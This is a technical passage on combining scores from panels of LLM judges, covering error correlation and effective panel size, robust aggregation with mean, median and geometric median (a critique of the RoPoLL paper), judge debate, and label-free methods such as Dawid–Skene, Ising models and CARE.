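A panel of N_eff independent judges would have variance σ²/N_eff. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

N_eff = N/[1 + (N − 1)g]

As N grows, this approaches 1/g.

| Error correlation g | 3 judges | 5 judges | 13 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 13.0 | none |
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.49 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
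| 0.71 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

With g = 0.49, then, ten more judges raise the effective number only from 1.5 to 1.9.

The choice of judges can matter more than how many there are. Suppose two judges from one family have an error correlation of 0.8, and a judge from another family has a correlation of 0.3 with each of them. The two judges from the same family count as 1.11 independent judges. One of them and the judge from the other family count as 1.54, and all three count as 1.55, so adding the second judge from the same family gains almost nothing.

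The formula covers only variance. A constant offset shared by every judge doesn't change g, because adding a constant to scores doesn't change their correlation. Thirteen judges could have g = 0 and count as thirteen, yet all score two points too high. In the previous section's example of a hundred judges with an average offset of 2, raising g from 0 to 0.49 increases the root mean square error only from 2.00 to 2.12.

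A content-dependent bias that the judges share raises g, because it makes them err together on the items it affects. If every judge adds one point to half of the answers, the bias has a variance of 0.25. If each judge also has independent noise with a variance of 1, g is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2.

### Correlated scores are not correlated errors

The 0.49 and 0.71 in the table come from Acharya and colleagues, who correlated the scores of 13 open-weight judges. The average correlation between two judges was 0.49 on both HelpSteer 2 and HelpSteer 3, whose reference labels come from people, and 0.71 on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. Using the formula, they concluded that even an unlimited panel would count as only about 2.0 independent judges on the first two benchmarks and 1.4 on the third.

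But the formula needs the correlation between the judges' errors, and these are correlations between their raw scores. Two accurate judges give similar scores because both respond to the quality of the answer. If quality has variance V across answers, and the judges' errors are unrelated to it, the correlation between two judges' scores is

r = (V + gσ²)/(V + σ²)

When V equals σ², judges with independent errors have r = 0.5. A score correlation of 0.49 is therefore compatible with g close to zero, in which case thirteen judges would count as nearly thirteen independent judges. If V is half of σ², the same correlation implies g = 0.235, and the thirteen judges count as 3.4. In this model g is never larger than r, so g is at most 0.49 and the effective size of the thirteen-judge panel is at least 1.9.

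Acharya and colleagues attribute the higher correlation on UltraFeedback to its GPT-4 labels. This is doubtful, since the correlation between two judges' scores does not involve the labels. Perhaps UltraFeedback's answers vary more in quality, which would raise r without changing g.

They also calculated a second correlation using the labels. For each judge and answer, they recorded a 1 if the judge's scores were within a chosen distance of the reference scores and a 0 otherwise, then correlated these values between judges. Depending on the distance, the average correlation was 0.47–0.53 on HelpSteer 2 and 0.45–0.53 on UltraFeedback, which would make three judges count as about 1.5 independent ones. The averages for the two benchmarks are now close, as one would expect if differences in quality had caused the earlier gap between 0.49 and 0.71.

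The indicator correlation is closer to what the formula needs, but noisy labels inflate it. When a label is wrong, judges that scored the answer correctly all appear to be wrong together. The effect is easiest to calculate for ordinary signed errors. If the label noise has variance U and is independent of the judges, the measured error correlation is

(gσ² + U)/(σ² + U)

With independent judges and labels as noisy as the judges, this is 0.5, although the true g is zero. On UltraFeedback the labels could also have the opposite effect, because a mistake that a judge shares with GPT-4 counts as a correct score and is left out of the measured shared error.

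The indicator also discards the direction of an error. If one judge scores two points too high and another scores two points too low, both get a 0, even though their errors cancel in the mean. But if the errors on a single score are normally distributed around zero, the indicator correlation is at most g², so an indicator correlation of 0.5 would require an error correlation of at least 0.71. The published range of 0.45 to 0.53 could therefore overestimate or underestimate g.

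For comparison, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* estimates that 32 judges are worth about two independent votes, which corresponds to g = 0.48. Wrong labels could inflate this value of g too.

A more direct way to estimate how far judges share errors is to subtract the reference label from each score, subtract each judge's average error, and correlate the remaining errors between judges. This takes little extra work. Acharya and colleagues have published their judges' scores and the reference labels, so anyone can run this calculation for that panel.

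If two people labelled every item independently, the evaluator can remove the label noise too. Let y₁ and y₂ be the two people's labels, and s_j and s_k the scores of two judges with similar error variance. Then

g = Cov(s_j − y₁, s_k − y₂)/Cov(s_j − y₁, s_j − y₂)

Each covariance uses both people's labels, so one person's random mistakes never appear on both sides of it. The method fails if the two people share a bias that varies between items, because that bias would look like an error shared by the judges.

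### What larger panels gain in practice

Acharya and colleagues also varied the number of judges from one to four. The composite's root mean square error fell sharply up to three judges and changed little with the fourth. This fits a g of about 0.5 but is weak evidence for it, because the error would level off even if the judges were independent. With independent judges, the part of the error due to noise would fall by 42% between one judge and three, and the fourth would reduce what remained by only 13%. A shared bias would flatten the curve further.

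*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* has a more direct test using repeated votes from one judge. The judge voted several times on each pair at a temperature of 0.7, which makes its output vary, and the majority decided. The study compares the majority's accuracy with two predictions. The first assumes that the votes are independent and that each has the same chance p of being right.

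The second prediction, from a beta-binomial model, lets the chance of being right vary from item to item. For each item, the model draws a chance q from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over the range from 0 to 1, with parameters

α = ps and β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of two votes on the same item. When ρ is near 0, q is close to p for every item and the votes are almost independent. When ρ is near 1, q is almost always close to 0 or 1, so the judge gets the same items wrong every time.

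If a judge is right 80% of the time, a majority of five independent votes would be right 94.2% of the time. The beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.7 predicts only 80.7%, so the four extra votes raise accuracy by less than one percentage point.

On LLMBar, ρ was 0.944–0.972 for the Qwen3 models and 0.664–0.706 for the MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Across the repeated-vote panels, predictions that assumed independent votes had a median error of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, another set of human-labelled comparisons. The beta-binomial model's median errors were 0.8 and 0.4 points, partly because ρ was estimated from the same votes.

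These correlations describe repeated votes by one judge, so they don't give the value of g for a panel of different models. But panels that mixed different judges also fell short of the accuracy expected from independent votes, perhaps partly because all the judges had the same prompt. A lower ρ doesn't show that a judge is less biased, since its verdicts may just vary more from run to run, which gives voting more noise to remove.

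### When judges discuss their verdicts

Some systems let the judges read one another's reasoning before the final verdict. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two such designs with GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. In the debate design, a judge gives a verdict, a critic challenges it, and the judge may revise it, for up to three rounds. In the meta-judge design, several judges work independently, and another model selects one of their verdicts or writes its own.

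They measured consistency, the share of verdicts that stay the same after a change to the prompt. The changes were swapping the answers, lengthening one of them, claiming that most people preferred one, and asking the judge to reason through the task first. Debate lowered consistency in the first round, and further rounds did not restore it. When DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself over MT-Bench answers, its consistency when the answers were swapped fell from 0.821 to 0.715 after one round and was 0.717 after three. With DeepSeek-V3 as critic, the Qwen judge's consistency fell from 0.772 to 0.594 after one round.

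The consistency measure that Ma and colleagues use can't establish their conclusion that debate amplifies bias, because consistency also falls when verdicts become more random. They encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, which could make verdicts less stable whatever the prompt. Consistency fell under all four prompt changes, as one would expect if debate made verdicts less stable in general. Repeating the debates with an unchanged prompt would separate the two explanations, as would counting how many verdicts changed in each direction.

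The critic's own sensitivity to answer order does seem to matter. In another experiment, the critic was a model modified so that answer order could not affect it. After three rounds of debate with this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency under swapping was 0.831 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.793 without debate and 0.648 after debating a copy of itself.

The meta-judge design had a much smaller effect. Overall consistency was slightly lower than a single judge's, typically by no more than 2%. The exception was swapping, where GPT-4o-mini's consistency on the second dataset rose from 0.793 to 0.854 when it wrote its own verdict after reading those of all four judges.

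Debate might still improve accuracy when one participant is much stronger. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B paired with the stronger GLM-5.1 rose by 24.3 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. It reached 89.7%, but GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%. Some of the rise may also be an artefact, because the software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not parse a first-round verdict, and the logs don't show how often this happened.

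Discussion also makes the judges' final verdicts depend on one another. To estimate g, an evaluator should therefore save each judge's verdict from before the discussion, along with the raw output and a record of any parsing failure.

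## Choose a rule that survives a minority of bad judges

A judge can be accurate on most answers and still fail badly on a few, for example by refusing to score them or giving them all the top mark. Robust statistics is the study of estimates that a few bad inputs cannot ruin, and Acharya and colleagues apply it to panels of judges. Their method, RoPoLL, keeps the same panel but combines the scores with the geometric median instead of the mean.

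### The contamination model and the breakdown point

RoPoLL rests on the contamination model described earlier, which the statistician Peter Huber published in 1964. In symbols, the score s_j of judge j follows the mixture

s_j ~ (1 − α_j)·P_j + α_j·Q_j

Here α_j is the judge's contamination rate, P_j is the source of its sound scores, and Q_j is the source of its corrupted scores, which can be anything. Whoever combines the scores doesn't know which source produced each one.

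Acharya and colleagues assume that the average contamination rate α is below one half. Above that, no rule can work without more information, because the corrupted scores could look exactly like sound scores for an answer of different quality. They also assume that sound scores are unbiased and that judges err independently, but real panels violate both assumptions.

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can move its result arbitrarily far. For the mean of N scores it is 1/N, since one corrupted score is enough. For the median it is N/2 rounded up, then divided by N. That is 2/3 for three judges, 2/4 for four and 3/5 for five, so panels of three and four both tolerate one bad judge and a panel of five tolerates two.

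The threshold still matters on a bounded scale, even though no score can be arbitrarily extreme. If sound judges give 7 and bad judges give 0, one bad judge out of three leaves the median at 7, but two bring it down to 0. Below the threshold, bad judges can still move the median, but only within the range of the sound judges' scores.

### The trimmed mean and the two medians

A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the scores, usually the same number from the top and the bottom, and averages the rest. For scores of 0, 6, 7, 7 and 8, the mean is 5.6, the mean after dropping the highest and lowest scores is 6.7, and the median is 7.

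It is hard to choose how many scores to trim. If two of the five judges fail and the scores are 0, 0, 7, 7 and 8, dropping one score from each end leaves a zero in, and the mean is 4.7. Trimming too many discards good scores. With three judges, the only way to trim is to drop the highest and lowest scores, which leaves the median.

Judges often score several attributes of an answer, such as helpfulness and honesty, and there are two ways to extend the median to that case. The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of each attribute separately. The geometric median treats each judge's scores as a point in space and finds the point z with the smallest total distance to all of them:

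geometric median = the z that minimises Σ_j ‖s_j − z‖

Here ‖s_j − z‖ is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences across the attributes. Minimising the sum of squared distances instead would give the mean, where a judge's pull grows with its distance from z. Every judge pulls equally hard on the geometric median, whatever its distance. With a single attribute, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

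### The Weiszfeld iteration with three judges

The geometric median has no general formula, so Acharya and colleagues compute it with the 1937 Weiszfeld iteration. It starts from the mean. Each step gives every judge a weight of 1 divided by its distance from the current estimate, then takes the weighted mean as the new estimate. The steps repeat until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose two judges score an answer (6, 7) and (7, 6) on two ten-point attributes, and a third fails, so the software records (0, 0). The mean is (4.33, 4.33). Each working judge's scores are 3.14 points from the mean and the failed judge's are 6.13, so the inverse-distance weights are 0.318, 0.318 and 0.163. The failed judge now has 20.4% of the total weight, and the weighted mean is (5.17, 5.17).

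| Step | Weight of the failed judge | Estimate for each attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Start (mean) | 33.3% | 4.33 |
| 1 | 20.4% | 5.17 |
| 2 | 12.1% | 5.72 |
| 3 | 7.5% | 6.01 |
| 4 | 5.5% | 6.14 |
| 5 | 4.8% | 6.19 |
| Limit | 4.4% | 6.21 |

The coordinate-wise median is (6, 6), because the scores on each attribute are 0, 6 and 7. If the working judges' average of 6.5 is right, the mean is too low by 2.17 points on each attribute, the coordinate-wise median by 0.5 and the geometric median by 0.29.

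The program needs a small minimum distance, because an estimate that lands exactly on a judge's scores would otherwise cause a division by zero. The calculation takes microseconds. The attributes should share a scale, since an attribute scored out of 100 would dominate the distances if the others were scored out of 5. The coordinate-wise median doesn't need a shared scale.

### How far off the coordinate-wise median is

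Acharya and colleagues prefer the geometric median because it uses all the attributes together. In their example, the correct scores are (2.5, 2.5) on a scale from 0 to 5. Three sound judges score close to that, and a bad judge gives (0, 5). They argue that the coordinate-wise median does not treat 0 and 5 as outliers because each is a plausible score on its own, but that the point (0, 5) is 3.54 away from the correct scores and the geometric median downweights it.

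But the coordinate-wise median works without detecting which scores are bad. On each attribute, three of the four scores are sound, so the median stays within their range. The table shows the example for three invented sets of sound scores, with the distance from (2.5, 2.5) in brackets.

| Sound judges | Mean | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at (2.5, 2.5) | (1.88, 3.13) [0.88] | (2.5, 2.5) [0] | (2.5, 2.5) [0] |
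| (2, 2), (2.5, 2.5), (3, 3) | (1.88, 3.13) [0.88] | (2.25, 2.75) [0.35] | (2.5, 2.5) [0] |
| (2, 2), (2.5, 3), (3, 2.5) | (1.88, 3.13) [0.88] | (2.25, 2.75) [0.35] | (2.47, 2.94) [0.44] |

The coordinate-wise median is off by at most 0.35, and some sound judges are off by more. In the last row, it is also closer to the truth than the geometric median. The example therefore gives little reason to reject the coordinate-wise median, though it is a good argument against the mean.

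The geometric median has a clearer advantage when two of three judges fail in different ways. Suppose the correct scores for four attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 4, are (2, 2, 2, 2). One judge gives those scores, and the others give (4, 4, 4, 0) and (4, 4, 0, 4). The coordinate-wise median is (4, 4, 2, 2), which is 2.83 from the correct scores, and the mean is 1.89 away. The geometric median is about (2.85, 2.85, 2, 2), which is 1.20 away, because the two bad judges err in opposite directions on the last two attributes. If both had given (0, 0, 0, 0), either median would also be all zeros, 4 points from the correct scores, and the mean would be 2.67 away.

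### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem limits the distance between the geometric median and the vector q of correct scores. With probability at least 1 − exp(−Nβ²/2),

‖geometric median − q‖ ≤ C·ρ

where

C = (1 − α − β)/√(1 − 2α − 2β)

ρ = σ·[C₁√d + √((1/c)·log(2(1 − α)/β))]

Here d is the number of attributes, σ measures the noise in sound scores, and β is a safety margin that can take any value between 0 and 1/2 − α. The proof by Acharya and colleagues gives C₁ ≈ 3.6 and c = 1/8. A large enough majority of judges probably score within ρ of the truth. When they do, the geometric median is at most C times ρ from the truth, whatever the other judges' scores are. C is 1.1 when α + β is 0.3 and grows without limit as α + β approaches one half.

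The guarantee is nearly useless for a panel of three judges. With four attributes, α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the limit is 12.6σ, and the theorem guarantees it with a probability of 5.8%. No choice of β raises that probability above about 21%. Reaching 95% with β = 0.2 takes 150 independent judges. On a scale from 0 to 4, two sets of four scores can't be more than 8 points apart, so a limit of 12.6σ excludes nothing once σ exceeds about 0.64.

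A second version of the theorem allows correlated judges. It holds with probability 1 − 1/(β²·N_eff), where N_eff is the effective number of judges. Since β is below one half, this probability is positive only if N_eff exceeds 4. Acharya and colleagues measured indicator correlations of 0.45 to 0.53, which limit N_eff to about 2 however large the panel is. They acknowledge that the probability is uninformative for their three-judge panels and value the result for its structure.

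They also prove a lower bound, which applies to every possible aggregation rule. In the worst case the expected error is at least

c′·σ·[√(d/N) + α/(1 − α)]

for some constant c′ > 0. The first term is ordinary noise, which shrinks as the panel grows. The second doesn't depend on N. It arises because two slightly different sets of correct scores can, with suitable contamination, produce exactly the same distribution of judges' scores, and then no number of judges can tell them apart. The constants in the proof put this floor at about 0.07σ for a contamination rate of 10% and 0.27σ for 30%.

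According to the abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, RoPoLL's error shrinks in proportion to σ√(d/N), but Acharya and colleagues withdraw that claim as incorrect in the full paper. They still describe the upper and lower bounds as matching on the noise term, although the corrected upper bound has no term that shrinks as N grows. In one simulation, 30% of the judges scored all five attributes ten points too high, and the sound judges' noise had a standard deviation of 0.3. The geometric median's error levelled off at about 0.29 as the panel grew towards 1,000 judges.

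### The experiment

The case for RoPoLL therefore depends more on the experiments than on the theorems. Acharya and colleagues had 13 open-weight models, with 4 to 675 billion parameters, score three datasets:

- HelpSteer 2: 1,000 answers with human ratings of five attributes from 0 to 4.
- UltraFeedback: 1,000 answers with GPT-4's ratings of four attributes from 1 to 5.
- HelpSteer 3: 100 pairs of answers in several languages, each with one preference score from −4 to 4, based on human preferences.

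They formed four panels of three judges and then corrupted each judge's scores for each answer with a probability of 0% to 50%. The corrupted scores were all zeros, mirror images of the correct scores, a random choice of the lowest or highest score for each attribute, or random numbers far off the scale. They compared the mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median by root mean square error (RMSE). On HelpSteer 3 the two medians are identical, because each judge gives an answer only one score.

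The most informative result is for random extremes, which stay on the scale. The errors quoted earlier for 30% corruption come from a panel of Ministral 14B, Gemma 12B and Nemotron 12B on HelpSteer 2. With the same judges' scores, the geometric median had an error of 1.18, about 19% lower than the mean's error of about 1.45. Mistral Large 3, a single judge with 675 billion parameters, had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption. The coordinate-wise median did worse than the geometric median in this test and about as well in the others. The calculation with two disagreeing bad judges suggests why it did worse here, since random extremes often disagree.

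Without corruption, the geometric median was only slightly less accurate than the mean. Its RMSE was at most 6.4% higher, and the median increase was 0.9%. Theory predicts a 16% increase for three judges scoring one attribute with independent, normally distributed noise. The measured increase is probably smaller because the judges share much of their error, which neither rule removes, and because the geometric median's disadvantage is smaller when there are several attributes.

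As a control, Acharya and colleagues replaced a varying share of the scores with the correct scores plus unbiased noise (standard deviation 0.8 points). All three rules became more accurate as that share rose, so the injected scores were evidently more accurate than the judges' own. The mean did slightly better than the other two rules, which supports using it when errors are unbiased. The control can't show which kind of error real judges make, although Acharya and colleagues cite it when they recommend RoPoLL as the default.

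### Where the largest gain comes from

The paper's most striking figure, a gain of about 540 times, is the off-scale result discussed earlier. Even the geometric median had an RMSE of 9.2 there, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 4. Clipping scores to the scale would turn most of the corrupted ones into 4s and most of the other corrupted ones into 0s. The clipped scores would then resemble those in the random-extremes test, where the gain was 19%.

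Acharya and colleagues claim in the ICML abstract reductions of "one to three orders of magnitude" for both off-scale corruption and corruption across attributes, but their published results support the claim only for off-scale corruption.

### Two bad scores out of three

The corruption in the experiment varies from answer to answer, so even at a low rate, at least two of the three judges sometimes fail on the same answer. If each judge fails independently with probability r, the chance that at least two fail is 3r²(1 − r) + r³. The table gives the chance that most of the panel fails.

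| Failure rate | 3 judges | 5 judges | 7 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 12.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Judges' failures are probably not independent, since a prompt that one judge refuses to assess may lead others to refuse too. If all three judges always failed on the same answers, a 10% failure rate would make the median unreliable on 10% of answers instead of 2.8%.

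Once two judges fail in the same way, the median is wrong by the full amount and the mean by two thirds of it. Suppose three judges are otherwise exact and every failure records the same wrong score, D points from the truth. The mean squared errors are then

mean: D²·(r + 2r²)/3

median: D²·(3r² − 2r³)

The median has a lower RMSE than the mean when the failure rate is below r = 1/6, or about 17%, and a higher one above that. For five judges, the crossover is at about 24%. This may be why the rules differed so little when the experiment replaced scores with zeros, at rates of up to 50%. The median's average bias stays smaller than the mean's up to a failure rate of 50%, so an evaluator who averages over many answers has reason to keep using the median at rates above the crossover.

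### Parser failures

All the corruption in these tests was artificial. Acharya and colleagues removed the judges' natural parser failures from the uncorrupted baseline and overwrote them with injected corruption in the other conditions. They say the most important next step is a large test on naturally occurring failures.

The natural failure rates show how much corruption a panel might face from parsing failures. Among the 13 open-weight judges, parsing failed on an average of 0.6% of answers in HelpSteer 2 (maximum 2.4%), 3.4% in HelpSteer 3, and none in UltraFeedback. At a 0.6% failure rate, recording failures as zeros lowers the average score of an answer worth 3 out of 4 by about 0.02 points, which hardly matters under any rule.

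The highest failure rate was the one in three mentioned earlier, on HelpSteer 3. The paper's text attributes it to Gemma 4B, the smallest judge, but the per-judge rates from Acharya and colleagues contradict this. None of the 13 open-weight judges exceeded 16%, and they averaged 3.4%. Including three Claude 4.5 models raised the average to 6.0%, so the Claude models must have averaged about 17%, and one of them must account for the 33%. A capable model can still fail often if it doesn't write its scores in the format the parser expects.

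Parser failures have a simpler remedy than a robust rule because the software can detect them. It can query the judge again and, if that fails, record the score as missing. If two judges give 7 and 8 and the third judge's score can't be parsed, recording a zero gives a mean of 5 and a median of 7, while leaving the score out gives 7.5 for both. Leaving out a generous or strict judge shifts the composite, so before combining scores the evaluator should subtract each judge's average offset or estimate the missing score. Recording each system's failure rate also helps show whether judges refuse one system's answers more often than another's.

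This remedy works only for failures that the parser can detect. A judge that gives every answer full marks still produces valid output, but taking the median score can help if the other judges are sound.

### Biases that no median removes

The judges in these experiments were biased, although the contamination model assumes that sound judges are not. In the breakdown by Acharya and colleagues, 12 of the 13 open-weight judges scored higher on average than the GPT-4 labels on UltraFeedback's honesty scale. The 13 judges' offsets from those labels have a mean and median of +0.42. The three judges in the panel with the 19% gain have offsets of +0.47, +0.54 and +0.61, with a mean and median of +0.54. GPT-4 may have been too strict, but if its labels are right, switching from the mean to the median would still leave the panel about half a point too generous.

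Biases in opposite directions are easier to handle. On truthfulness, Gemma 4B scored 0.52 points too high, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.80 too low and Qwen3 32B scored 0.01 too low. A panel of these three would have a mean offset of −0.10 and a median offset of −0.01. Either rule would work, although the median would rely on the middle judge being the accurate one.

### When to use the mean, the median or the geometric median

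The mean is a reasonable choice once the software clips scores to the scale and treats failures as missing, provided that no single judge has a much larger bias than the rest. It uses all the judges' information and makes finer distinctions. Three judges who give whole numbers from 1 to 5 can produce 13 different means but only five medians, so the median creates more ties between similar answers. As the example with five judges and one long answer showed, the mean also does less damage than the median when most of a panel has a mild bias. (If most judges accept bad answers, a minority veto, which lets a few judges reject an answer, may do better than either.)

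The ordinary median is better when each answer gets one score and a minority of judges may be badly wrong without producing invalid output. An odd number of judges is preferable, and five protect noticeably better than three. With two judges, the median equals the mean and offers no protection.

The geometric median is worth using when judges score several attributes on the same scale and a judge that fails tends to get all of them wrong. If a judge fails on only one attribute, the geometric median also gives less weight to its good scores on the others, so the coordinate-wise median may be better. The evidence for choosing between the two is thin because it comes from one research group's tests with artificial corruption. All the rules use the same judge scores, so an evaluator can calculate each of them with almost no extra work and read the judges' raw output for the answers where the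 rules differ most.

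## Separate quality from a bias most judges share, without human labels

A median uses only one answer's scores at a time, so it can't reveal that the same judges overrate every long answer. Other methods infer how accurate each judge is from how often it agrees with the others across hundreds or thousands of answers. In principle, these methods need no human labels, though some of the published tests used them.

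### How agreement can reveal accuracy

Suppose three judges each call an answer good or bad, half of the answers are good, and each judge is equally accurate on both kinds. If the judges err independently once the truth is fixed, the correlation between the verdicts of judges j and k is

r_jk = (2p_j − 1)(2p_k − 1)

where p is a judge's accuracy. Three judges give three correlations, which is enough to solve for the three accuracies. For the first judge,

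(2p_1 − 1)² = r_12·r_13/r_23

If the three judges' accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%, the correlations are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula then gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2p_1 − 1 is 0.8 and p_1 is 90%, found without any human labels. The equation also has the solution −0.8, which would make all three judges worse than chance, so the method has to assume that judges mostly beat chance.

The calculation gives very inaccurate results if two judges make the same mistakes. Suppose the first judge is 90% accurate, while the other two always agree with each other and are right 70% of the time. The correlations are now 0.32, 0.32 and 1. The formula gives the two identical judges an accuracy of 100% and the first judge 66%.

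### The method of Dawid and Skene

The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a more general method in 1979. It works for any larger number of judges, and it estimates two rates for each judge: α_j, the share of good answers that the judge approves, and β_j, the share of bad answers that it rejects. The method can't calculate these rates without knowing which answers are good, and it can't infer which answers are good without the rates, so it alternates between the two:

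1. Give each answer a starting probability of being good, such as the share of judges that approved it.
2. Estimate every judge's α_j and β_j, counting each answer as good or bad in proportion to its current probability. Estimate π, the overall share of good answers, in the same way.
3. Use these rates to recalculate each answer's probability of being good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

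Step 3 assumes that the judges err independently given the truth, so each verdict adds a separate term:

log [P(good)/P(bad)] = log [π/(1 − π)] + Σ_approve log [α_j/(1 − β_j)] + Σ_reject log [(1 − α_j)/β_j]

Jain and colleagues found agreeable judges that accept 96% of valid items and reject only 25% of invalid ones. An approval from such a judge adds log(0.96/0.75), or 0.25, to the log-odds that an answer is good. A rejection adds log(0.04/0.25), or −1.83, so it counts about seven times as much. With five of these judges, a majority vote passes 90% of the bad answers. If half of the answers are good, the Dawid–Skene rule passes an answer only when all five judges approve it, which lets through 24% of the bad answers but also rejects 18% of the good ones.

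All five judges in this example are equally lenient, but the method still corrects for their leniency because they wrongly approve different answers. It would fail if they all approved the same bad answers.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, simulated six judges that err independently. When the judges varied widely in quality, learning the weights this way raised accuracy from 59.7% for a plain majority vote to 72.6%. When all six were good, it made almost no difference.

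Dawid–Skene is less reliable with real judges. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, it beat a majority vote at detecting toxic comments, by 73.5% to 69.1%. But on PKU-Better, a set of human preferences between pairs of answers, it was right only 55.1% of the time, against 70.1% for the majority vote. Shared mistakes are a likely cause, since they can make a group of weak judges look accurate.

### Adding links between judges

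Balasubramanian and colleagues drop the independence assumption by using an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. Let J_j be 1 if judge j approves an answer and 0 if it rejects it. For an answer with true label y,

log P(J | y) = constant + Σ_j h_j·J_j + Σ_j<k W_jk·J_j·J_k

The field h_j sets how readily judge j approves. The coupling W_jk is positive if judges j and k approve together more often than their separate habits would explain, and negative if they do so less often. If all the couplings are zero, the judges are independent and the model reduces to Dawid and Skene's.

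In the simpler version of the model, the couplings are the same for good and bad answers. The best rule is still a weighted vote, but the weights account for judges that repeat one another. In the fuller version, the couplings depend on the label, so joint approval by two particular judges is itself evidence of whether the answer is good. The fuller version needs more data. With ten judges, it has 111 parameters, compared with 66 for the simpler version and 21 for Dawid–Skene.

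Balasubramanian and colleagues fit the model with the same alternating steps, using an approximation because calculating the constant takes a lot of computation. The fit also has to attribute part of the judges' agreement to the truth and the rest to the couplings, and without labels that split can be wrong.

### When independence makes a rule confidently wrong

Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a case with three judges, where the first and third usually vote alike and the second usually disagrees with them. The first judge rejects an answer and the other two approve it. Under the true model, the answer has a 3.8% chance of being good. A rule that uses each judge's exact approval rates but assumes the judges are independent gives a chance of 96.8%.

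This example is extreme, and its numbers were chosen to produce this result. The first and third judges approve bad answers far more often than good ones, and this combination of votes occurs on only about 0.25% of answers. Over all eight combinations, the independence rule is wrong 16.2% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the best possible rule. The independence rule's false confidence is a more serious fault than its extra errors, and it matters if an evaluator uses the probabilities to decide which answers a person should check.

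They also prove that adding judges may not help, even when every judge beats chance. In an invented example, half of the answers are good. Each judge independently has an 80% chance of rejecting a bad answer. On nine in ten good answers, 95% of the judges approve, but on the rest they share a misconception and 95% reject. Each judge is therefore right on 86% of good answers and 80% of bad ones. Yet a majority vote of a thousand judges rejects one good answer in ten, as does any weighted vote that assumes independence.

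A rule based on the full pattern of judgments would make almost no mistakes, because 80% of the judges reject a bad answer and 95% reject a misunderstood good one. But it would pass some answers because too many judges had rejected them for them to be bad. An evaluator would need strong outside evidence before trusting such a rule. The theorem covers only the ideal rule, which requires knowing the true model. Balasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not extended it to the approximate fitting they use in practice.

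### Ising models with ten real judges

The experiments used ten judges: three Claude 4.5 models, two open models from OpenAI, three Llama models and two from DeepSeek. They judged whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a news summary was correct. The table gives the accuracy of four rules.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, independent judges | Ising, same couplings | Ising, couplings differ by label |
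|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

The Ising models scored 6.4 to 9.8 percentage points higher than the weighted vote. The fuller version was slightly better on two tasks and slightly worse on summaries, the task with the fewest examples for fitting it.

Two things weaken the result. Balasubramanian and colleagues tuned the fitting by hand "for best performance", which suggests they looked at labelled results, so an evaluator with no labels might gain less. They also don't report any single judge's accuracy. About half of the summaries were correct, so the majority vote did little better than guessing, and the best single judge may have done much better.

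The couplings also help with choosing a panel of judges. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet were the most strongly coupled pair on every task. On toxicity, the average coupling was 0.44 among the Claude models and 0.30 between models from different companies. But on relevance the averages were 0.40 and 0.375, so mixing companies would have added little independence. On summaries, the two DeepSeek models were no more coupled than models from different companies. Some of this coupling may reflect finer differences in quality that several judges notice but a good-or-bad label leaves out, rather than error.

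### CARE step by step

Couplings describe pairs of judges. A preference for long answers is better described as a hidden factor that affects many judges at once, and this is the approach of CARE, the method of Zhao and colleagues. The version for numerical scores, CARE-SVD, has five steps:

1. Put the scores in a matrix with one row for each answer and one column for each judge.
2. Calculate the covariances between the judges and invert the covariance matrix. The result is the precision matrix Θ. An entry of Θ is zero if two judges' scores are unrelated once the other judges' scores are known.
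3. Split Θ into S − L. The matrix S is sparse, meaning mostly zeros, and holds direct links between particular judges. The matrix L has low rank, meaning that a few hidden factors generate all its entries.
4. Find the eigenvectors of L. Each one describes a factor by giving every judge a loading, which is roughly how strongly the judge responds to that factor. Take the factor with the largest eigenvalue as quality and treat the others as biases, which Zhao and colleagues call confounders.
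5. Use the loadings to weight the judges, and add up their weighted scores.

The split in step 3 minimises

½‖Θ − (S − L)‖² + γ·(‖S‖₁ + τ‖L‖*)

The first term measures how badly S − L fits Θ. ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of S, and penalising it pushes most entries to zero. ‖L‖* is the sum of L's singular values, and penalising it keeps the number of factors small. The evaluator chooses γ and τ.

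For step 5, Zhao and colleagues recommend subtracting the other factors when they overlap with quality:

w = λ₁u₁ − λ₂u₂ − λ₃u₃ − …

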